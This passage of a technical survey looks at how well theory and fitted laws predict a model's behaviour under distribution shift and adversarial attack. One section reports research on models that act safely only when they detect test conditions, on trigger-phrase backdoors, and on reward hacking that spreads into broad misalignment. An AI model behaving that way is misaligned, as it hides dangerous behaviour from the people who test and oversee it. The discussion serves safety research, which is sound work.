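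It is disputed whether the theory's results for Bayesian learning apply to gradient descent, which follows a single path and doesn't weight regions of parameter space. In the comments on Chan's post, one defender of the theory accepts this gap and grants that showing generalisation is possible doesn't explain why it happens. He expects the Bayesian weights to govern much of what gradient descent does, but says that the work remains to be done. A critic doubts that the formula applies to networks with more parameters than data, because the terms it leaves out may be larger than those it keeps. The defender replies that such approximations often work outside the range where they are proved, and that only experiments can settle the matter.

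### When each token is seen once

For large language models, the generalisation gap is often a minor concern. If a model trains on its text only once, every batch is new, so the loss on a batch before the update is a fair estimate of the loss on held-out text. Finzi and colleagues note that when training makes few passes over the data, the gap is extremely small compared with the irreducible loss and the error from imperfect fitting. A forecaster can then focus on those two quantities, which a scaling law already covers.

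The generalisation gap returns when a developer repeats data, because later passes test the model on text it has already learned from. In the bounds, D counts only fresh tokens. If a developer reaches 20 training tokens per parameter by making four passes over a quarter of the text, q becomes four times as large, and the bound on the gap in Finzi and colleagues' example rises from 1.8 nats to about 6. With ten passes over a tenth of the text, the bound exceeds 11 nats and becomes vacuous. Measured losses rise much less. According to the fitted laws for repeated data, four passes over a text lower the loss almost as much as one pass over four times as much fresh text. A developer who has to reuse text will therefore get a better forecast from those laws than from the bound.

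## Can performance on a different kind of data be predicted?

Performance on a different kind of data can often be predicted if the forecaster first tests a few other models on a sample of that data. Across many image models, accuracy on unfamiliar images is related to accuracy on familiar ones by a simple curve, and language models' losses on different kinds of text are related in the same way. Theory does not provide these curves in advance, and some changes in the data do not produce one. Forecasts are weakest for how a trained model will act in dangerous situations, because developers cannot safely test it there.

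### A bound with an unknown term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended the classical bounds to a classifier that learns from one distribution, the source, and then works on another, the target. Apart from sampling error, their bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the classifier's error rate on new data of the kind it was trained on. The divergence, ½d, measures how much the two kinds of data differ, based on disagreements between classifiers in the class. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between those shares for any pair in the class. Estimating ½d requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the class achieves.

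The proof compares the trained classifier with the ideal one, meaning the classifier that achieves λ. The trained classifier errs on a target input only if the ideal one errs there or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, a ½d of 30 points and a λ of 4 points, the target error is at most 39%.

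The bound is loose because its divergence term depends on the worst pair of classifiers in the class. It becomes useless for networks that can memorise random labels. One such network can answer 0 for every example in both samples, while another answers 0 for the source examples and 1 for the target examples. Their disagreement rate rises from 0% on the source sample to 100% on the target sample, so the estimated divergence is 100 points, even if both samples come from the same distribution.

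Simple classifiers don't escape the problem, because the full bound adds a term for sampling error:

4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

V is the VC dimension, m is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a linear classifier of MNIST digits, V is 785. With 50,000 images from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term alone is 240 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 46 million images from each distribution.

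The forecaster cannot measure λ without labels from the target, and with enough labels, measuring the classifier's error directly is easier. Assuming λ is small is risky. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then serves a new user. If the new user wants the messages the others marked as spam, λ is large, however similar the two sets of mail look.

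Later bounds have much the same weakness. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 of them. They list 22 as containing a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, and none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. They then tested four bounds on digits and X-rays, under conditions chosen to favour the theory, and all four were vacuous. Some became tight with data-dependent priors, but using these moves much of the learning into the prior, as it does for the image-classifier bounds.

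The tightest bound computable entirely from the available data used importance weighting. Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans come from an old machine and 90% from a new one, and a classifier errs on 20% of the old machine's scans and 2% of the new one's. Its overall error is 3.8%. At a second hospital with the opposite proportions, the error should be 18.2%. The forecaster gets this figure from the first hospital's data by counting each old-machine scan nine times and each new-machine scan as one ninth. The large weight magnifies the sampling error from the few old-machine scans, and the method fails for a machine that the first hospital never used. It also assumes that the same scan would have the same correct label at both hospitals, which cannot be checked with unlabelled scans.

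### Accuracy on a line

Measured accuracies are much more regular than the bounds suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

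CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The last column of the table applies these formulas to several of the models used to fit them, so its values are not true forecasts.

| Model | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
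| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| Fisher vectors | ImageNet | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% |

Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered almost exactly their original ImageNet accuracies. An unintended difference in data cleaning had therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their models to the old test images over the years, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, but they lost less. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since 10,000 images give a margin of about one point.

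A straight line fits poorly for weak models, such as the Fisher vectors in the last row. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) therefore converts each accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A line through ResNet-152 and AlexNet predicts 25.0% for the Fisher vectors on this scale and 21.4% on the ordinary scale. Their actual accuracy is 24.1%.

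Using this scale, Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models on many kinds of shift. The line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on its new test set explained 99.6% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region, the figure was 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, neural networks and much older methods fell on the same lines. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

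Developers can test a few small models on both kinds of data, fit a line relating the two accuracies, and use it to convert a forecast of accuracy on familiar data into one for the new data. They need labelled examples of the new data to do this, so the method doesn't work for kinds of data that nobody has sampled yet.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears and when it fails. Suppose the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with opposite centres, μ and −μ, and the same spread, described by a covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights w then has an accuracy, in standard deviations, of

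(w · μ) / √(wᵀΣw)

If a shift moves the centres closer together or enlarges the spread equally in all directions, this number changes by the same factor for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line. If the shift changes the shape of the clouds, the factor depends on w, and classifiers with equal accuracy on the original data can differ in accuracy on the shifted data.

Suppose one input feature has a centre of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has a centre of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses only one of these features is 84% accurate, whichever feature it uses. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers accuracy to 81% for a classifier that uses the first feature and to 58% for one that uses the second. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images was one of the shifts for which Miller and colleagues found no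 clean linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data.

A more worrying break occurs on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which models look for tumours. The test images come from a hospital that the training data don't include. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

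Pretraining can also move models to a different line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained from scratch, whose results scattered much more widely around their trend. A forecaster who fitted the line to one group would therefore mispredict the other.

The relation can even reverse, so that the models with the best accuracy on familiar data have the worst accuracy on new data. Sanyal and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024) that wrong labels in the training data and irrelevant input features are together enough to cause this. A model has to rely on the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. This does little harm while those features are distributed as they were in training, but it can lower accuracy when they shift. More training data did not solve the problem and could make it worse.

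### From one loss to another

For language models, the corresponding relation is between losses. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a shifted power law links a model's training loss to its loss on other data:

L_new − E_new = K (L_old − E_old)^κ

K and κ are fitted constants, and each E is a loss floor. The formula follows from ordinary scaling laws, because if both excess losses fall as powers of compute, one is a constant times a power of the other. Halving the excess on the old data also halves it on the new data if κ = 1, but lowers it by only 29% if κ = 0.5.

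Similar formulas relate the losses of models trained on different datasets, even when one dataset is entirely code and the other contains none. The predictions remained accurate at 20 times the largest amount of compute used in the fit, and in some settings they were more accurate than extrapolating a scaling law for a single dataset. Drawing the curve also takes less work for text than for images, because measuring loss on a new kind of text requires no human labels.

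The choice of pretraining data largely determines which curve a model follows. Lourie and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, hyperparameters or tokeniser. A developer can therefore keep using a curve after changing the architecture, but should refit it after changing the data mixture. The result doesn't make every task score predictable, because equally capable models can still improve irregularly.

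*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* addresses a related question, which is whether more compute closes the gap between two kinds of data. If the loss on each falls as a power of compute C, with exponents b_base and b_new, the ratio of the losses is

G(C) = g C^(b_base − b_new)

where g sets the initial gap. If the new data's exponent is larger, the ratio falls and the new data catches up.

The team fitted this law to 255 models, 85 on each of three training sets. For models trained on one set, the loss on humanities exam questions was 29% higher than on science and technology questions at 10¹⁸ operations, but only 3% higher at 10²⁰. Extending that trend to 10²¹ operations would make the humanities loss 8% lower, though the trend may not continue. The formula has no loss floor, so it describes the measured range more reliably than it forecasts results far beyond it. With a different training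 set, the humanities loss was still 12% higher at 10²⁰ operations, which is further evidence that the training data affect the gap.

The team also measured loss on written English from different countries, relative to American English. With scale, performance on some countries' English caught up, on some it fell further behind, and on others it did neither. Performance tended to improve faster for countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of about 0.82 to 0.84.

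### Equal scores, different behaviour

The Camelyon17 models are an example of underspecification, which means that the training data do not determine a single solution. D'Amour and colleagues described the problem in 2020. When they trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the copies had nearly equal test scores but performed differently on stress tests.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example. A learner must work out a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. It sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. The learner's answer for 0 therefore depends on its prior preferences. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which gives 0. The remainder of x + (x − 4)(x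 − 8)(x − 11) after dividing by 19 fits the observations equally well and gives 9.

The same ambiguity affects an image classifier that learns to identify water birds by the water behind them. Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether an ideal learner with the same information would also rely on the water. If so, a better training algorithm won't help, and the developer needs to supply more information, such as pictures of water birds on land. Nobody can run the ideal learner, so this is a way of thinking about the failure rather than a practical test.

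A forecaster can at least estimate how much underspecification matters for a known shift by training several copies of the model and comparing their accuracy on a sample of the new data. If the copies differ widely, a single predicted accuracy is misleading, and the forecast should be a range. Training even a second copy of a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

### How will a trained model act in new situations?

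Distribution shift is also a central concern in AI safety. Developers train models to behave well in a large but limited set of situations and need to know how those models will act elsewhere. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that many safety failures come from incorrect behaviour under distribution shift. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the central problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". A hospital can test a classifier on scans from a new machine and correct it, but developers cannot test a model by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

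Ebtekar and colleagues show that safe behaviour in training proves little by itself about whether a model will be safe in use. They define "saferous" to mean safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but not in use, every safe answer in training is also saferous, so the same data could produce a safe model or a saferous one. They add that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing a condition of this kind.

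This logical point doesn't imply that saferous models are likely. Plain safety looks like the simpler rule, and a learner biased toward simple rules might learn it. But the added condition requires little extra complexity to represent if the model already computes it for another reason, for example if it can distinguish tests from real use.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that simplicity may even favour the wrong solution. They note that most alignment methods shape the training data, which affects a model's internal structure only indirectly. In singular learning theory, the trade-off between fit and complexity can favour a simple but misaligned solution over a complex, intended one, even when the intended one fits the data better.

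If the misaligned solution's loss is 1 nat higher on only one training example in 10,000, and its learning coefficient is lower by 10, the theory favours it until there are about 1.4 million examples. If no training examples distinguish the two solutions, the theory favours the simpler one regardless of the amount of data. As with the rest of the theory, the main uncertainty is whether these results carry over to gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the argument as a reason to study how data shape a model's internal structure, not as a forecast about any particular model.

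Prediction also has a formal limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that every algorithm that labels agents safe or unsafe is wrong about some agent. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. This rules out a perfect general test, but an imperfect one could still be useful, and the proof gives little information about how often a good test would fail on the models that developers actually build.

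### Which training carries over?

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

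In one variation of the experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The code was insecure in both cases, so a forecast based only on the code would have missed the difference. In another variation, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. It then gave misaligned answers mainly when the prompt contained the trigger, and otherwise seemed normal. Such a model could look safe in tests that lack the trigger and still be dangerous, although here the researchers created the condition deliberately.

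Anthropic observed a similar spread, this time starting from reward hacking, according to passages that arngrimr quotes in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. As soon as a model learned to do this, its results worsened sharply on all of the company's misalignment evaluations, even though Anthropic had not trained it in the other kinds of bad behavior they measured.

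Good behaviour can also generalise to different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on scenarios similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

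Developers can learn from these experiments that a better score on a test resembling the training data is weak evidence of better conduct elsewhere, and that a wide range of tests is more informative. But the researchers found out what carried over by training and testing the models. No formula comparable to a scaling law would have predicted the 20% in Betley and colleagues' experiment from the 6,000 examples.

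### Testing on fresh requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a framework called Aligned-PAC for turning such tests into a statistical guarantee. Developers write many separate requirements instead of one objective that captures everything they want. Each requirement has its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat these requirements as draws from a larger population and study whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets new ones.

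Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use self-driving cars to explain why one average isn't enough. A model that learns to imitate human drivers can lower its average loss by predicting ordinary driving more precisely while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. If ordinary driving and hazard avoidance are separate requirements, predicting more precisely on an empty road cannot make up for failing the hazard test, and that test can be given a large weight even if hazards are rare.

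To check a finished model, the developer draws N fresh requirements, tests the model on k examples of each, and compares the result with the same measurement on the training requirements. For a requirement with loss u and threshold τ, the penalty is (u − τ)² if u is above τ and zero otherwise. The difference between the average penalties on the two sets is the misalignment gap. To estimate it to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

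N = 8 log(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

rounded up to whole numbers. For a tolerance of 0.1 at 95% confidence, this means 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples as the tolerance shrinks. The guarantee holds for a network of any size, because the developer fixes the model before the test, as with an ordinary held-out test set.

Because the penalty is squared, that tolerance is weaker than it looks. Losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, so a model that missed every threshold by 0.3 would have an average penalty of 0.09. A tolerance of 0.01 would require about 350,000 fresh requirements, and a model could still meet it while failing one requirement in a hundred as badly as possible. This is a serious limitation for a developer worried about a single catastrophic failure.

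The guarantee also depends on drawing the fresh requirements independently from a population that represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing such a population is an open problem, as is knowing when training on some requirements will carry over to others. In the saferous example, if every fresh requirement uses examples that look like tests, a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them all.

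## Can resistance to adversarial inputs be predicted?

Researchers have fitted scaling laws that predict fairly well how often an image classifier will withstand one standard set of attacks. These laws do not cover other attacks, and the trends for language models are less regular. Theory explains why robust models need more data and parameters than models that are only accurate, but its estimates for real data are rough.

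### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For CIFAR-10 images, the attacker can usually change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within this limit.

In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note that most networks withstand random noise unless it is very strong. Yet for almost any image, some tiny change makes the network give a wrong answer. A linear classifier, which predicts the sign of a weighted total of its inputs, shows how both can be true. If each of the d input numbers can change by at most ε, the total can change by at most

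ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The total changes most when every small change pushes it in the same direction. If each weight is either 1/√d or −1/√d, the largest possible change is ε√d, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by only ε. The table uses a limit of 8/255 throughout.

| Image | Input numbers | Typical effect of random changes | Largest possible effect |
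|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.03 | 12.2 |

A CIFAR-10 image with a total of 1 is therefore safe from random changes of this size but not from the worst changes of the same size. Neural networks are nonlinear but may behave almost linearly close to a given image. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) lists this near-linearity among several proposed explanations for adversarial vulnerability, along with too little model capacity and misleading correlations in the data. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

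### Why ordinary test accuracy is no guide

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) points out that statistical learning guarantees good results only on average, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst input near each test image. A network can be wrong somewhere near every test image and still have almost no test error, because natural images almost never fall in those places. The network in the two-sphere experiment behaved this way.

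RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Its table from late 2020 includes four published defences with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

| Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 91.51% | 34.22% |
| 90.84% | 1.35% |
| 91.03% | 0.00% |

A network with no defence had the highest ordinary accuracy in the table, 94.78%, but its robust accuracy was 0.00%. Models with equal ordinary accuracy can differ by 66 percentage points under attack, so the lines that relate accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar photographs don't predict robust accuracy.

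The most common defence is adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm searches for the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered images.

### Why robustness takes more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple task with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers, equal to θ for one class or −θ for the other, plus Gaussian noise. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise is weak enough for a learner to reach 99% accuracy on unperturbed inputs from a single training example.

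Robust accuracy needs on the order of ε²√d examples when the noise is near the upper end of that range. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with about log d times fewer examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing, whatever its architecture or optimiser.

The reason is the same as for the linear classifier. A natural learner averages its examples, after reversing the sign of those from the second class. The average is θ plus leftover noise in every entry. On a new example the effects of this noise mostly cancel, but an attacker can change the example so that they add up. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise.

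Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The attacker can change each number by 0.5, a tenth of that standard deviation. A short calculation gives the following accuracies.

| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 56% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

If each input had 100 times as many numbers, and enough extra noise to keep the ordinary task about equally hard, the learner would need about ten times as many examples.

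How many more examples robustness requires depends heavily on the data, however. In a second task, every input number is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 erases any small change, so it needs only one example to be robust. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, which may be why robustness is easier to achieve on them. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a network fitted its training images completely, even under attack, but reached only 47% on attacked test images, as would be expected if it had too little training data.

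### Why robustness may take more parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a classifier with Lipschitz constant L outputs 1 for an image, no change to the image smaller than 1/L can flip the output's sign, so a small constant guarantees robustness.

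They consider networks with N parameters that fit D training examples of d numbers each. If the network fits the labels more closely than their noise would allow an ideal predictor to, then, apart from constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

√(Dd/N)

A smooth fit therefore needs about D × d parameters, whereas about D are enough just to fit the data.

Like the classical bounds, the proof relies on counting functions. In high dimensions, a smooth function gives almost the same output for nearly all inputs, so it rarely matches a varied set of labels. The chance that one such function matches D random labels is at most about e^(−Dd/L²). A network with N parameters can represent roughly e^N distinguishable functions, so N must be at least about Dd/L² for any of them to be likely to fit.

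MNIST has 60,000 training images (D) of 784 pixels each (d), so the law gives 47 million parameters. Digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke try an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which lowers the figure to between 0.9 and 9 million. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law is closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

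They also suggest that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest that anyone had trained robustly had about a billion. That figure assumes that the images' effective dimension is only a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each image. They cite another estimate of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters, but warn that such estimates may not suit their theorem. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure for this purpose.

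The theorem makes three main assumptions: the network's output varies smoothly with parameters of bounded size, the labels contain noise, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then falls to about √(D/N), so a number of parameters proportional to D might be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later versions that cover common classification losses.

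Every version of the law gives a minimum network size for robustness, but a network larger than that may still not be robust. The law also concerns how well the network fits its training data and measures a change to the input by its overall length, whereas most experiments measure accuracy on test images and limit the change to each pixel.

### What the kernel can predict

For a wide, lazy network, the neural tangent kernel determines the average output after training for any input, including an adversarially altered one. Tsilivis and Kempe used the kernel to calculate which altered images such a network would get wrong before any training took place. Real two-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks also misclassified those images, provided the networks were wide and their learning rates small.

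The kernel also suggests why the weakness appears. The network first learns the kernel's patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which tend to remain useful when the image changes slightly. Many of the patterns it learns later help on ordinary images but fail under tiny changes, so the network becomes more accurate but less robust as ordinary training continues.

This calculation fails for adversarially trained networks, which are the ones a developer would most like to predict. Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training changes the kernel much faster than ordinary training does, creating new robust features and giving them more weight. The initial kernel can therefore predict that an undefended network will fail, as such networks usually do, but not how robust an adversarially trained one will become. Keeping only the robust features of an undefended network was also not enough for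 robust classification.

### Scaling laws for image classifiers

Forecasters have no usable theory of adversarial robustness, so they fit curves to results from adversarially trained models. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and took the best robust accuracy at each level of compute, C. Over a hundredfold range of compute, this accuracy grew only as C^0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%.

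They also predicted robust accuracy from the training recipe alone, and the predictions closely matched the results of runs left out of the fit. This was an easier test than forecasting a larger model, because those runs used the same range of settings as the runs in the fit.

The details of a recipe can greatly affect results. Debenedetti and colleagues got only 59.92% with a set-up whose developers had reported 63.58%, and careful checks did not explain the difference. If the exponent of 0.01 is accurate, closing that gap by increasing compute alone would take nearly 400 times as much.

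Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a more detailed law. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images each. Their formula is Chinchilla's with an adjustment for image quality:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 (1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 (1 + F)^0.16

L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, D is the number of training images, and F measures how far the synthetic images differ from real ones, with 0 meaning no difference. A straight line converts the loss to robust accuracy:

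robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

The team's best model had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, using about six times the compute of the largest run in the fit. With F = 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.7%. The model scored 73.71% on AutoAttack, a record at the time. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because the conversion was for a weaker attack that usually gives accuracies about a point higher, and the team had also mixed in some real images.

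The law also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute budget. A model with 79 million parameters and the same budget scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

### A ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters and data, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 84% when F = 1.65 and about 90% when the synthetic images are perfect. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

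The ceiling is much less certain than the slow progress toward it, because the ceiling depends on a loss floor that nobody can observe. Another formula the team fitted has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling from 90% to 87%. For a run of 10²⁵ operations on one set of images, a third approach, which has no floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 (88% robust accuracy), while the two formulas with floors predict 0.61 (80%) and 0.63 (79%).

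To find out whether a ceiling makes sense, the team showed people the 2,629 attacked images that its best model had misclassified. If people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fit. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

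The agreement between the human figure and the fitted ceiling is weak evidence. Only three people took part, all members of the research team. The attack had also altered the images to fool one particular model, and attacking a different model would have produced different images. The study does show that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, because some of its attacked images no longer have a correct answer.

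*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the best model on RobustBench for this test had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, only 1.6 points above the 2024 record. That model has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model but adds the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations in a trained network's internal features. A scaling law fitted to model size and data would not have predicted that gain.

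Forecasting robust accuracy also requires forecasting how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary images when it is made robust. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones, matching the architecture as closely as possible. On average, the robust models lost 7.6 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet under the per-pixel limits, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

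### Language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. It measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that an attack made wrong.

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no visible difference. The compute used for the attack had a more regular effect than model size, with success rising smoothly as compute increased.

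Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. They also kept more of their robustness when the researchers changed the threat model slightly, though no model reliably kept it after a larger change.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the developer uses more compute for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 10 times as much compute when the developer used 100 times as much. But the curves also moved in the defender's favour as models grew, so very large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates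 well beyond the models tested.

Newer studies also disagree about whether larger models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compares 21 language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and finds that robustness rises with capacity. Models that did the task poorly to begin with had almost no robustness, whatever their size. Depth had diminishing returns, and a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters withstood less tampering than a related 12-layer model with 590 million.

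*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests reward models, which score a language model's answers, at sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often on larger models.

Letting a model compute for longer before it answers may also improve robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds large gains, but only if training has prepared the model to follow its security rules on unfamiliar inputs. Most models in the study were small and processed both images and text. Better results on ordinary inputs did not guarantee better results under attack.

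### Why the laws cover only the attacks measured

Scaling laws for ordinary loss work because every model is tested on held-out text from the same source. An attacker chooses inputs to suit each model, so there is no fixed test distribution to extrapolate to. Researchers can only run the attacks they have and count the inputs the model still gets right. The resulting accuracy is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could succeed where theirs failed.

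A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under a given attack, but no information about attacks that nobody ran. The constants in a fitted law and the ceiling calculated from them have the same limitation.

A model's resistance can differ widely even between known types of input change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, on average, random perturbations fooled 36 image models 8% of the time and geometric masks fooled them 45% of the time. The model that masks fooled least often, 4.1% of the time, was only average against random perturbations. A scaling law fitted to one type of change could therefore rank models wrongly on another.

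A developer who uses such a forecast should report the attack, its limit and its compute budget along with the predicted accuracy, and refit the law when a stronger attack appears. RobustBench accepts new attacks designed for particular defences, and adding one to a model's existing tests can lower its robust accuracy but not raise it.
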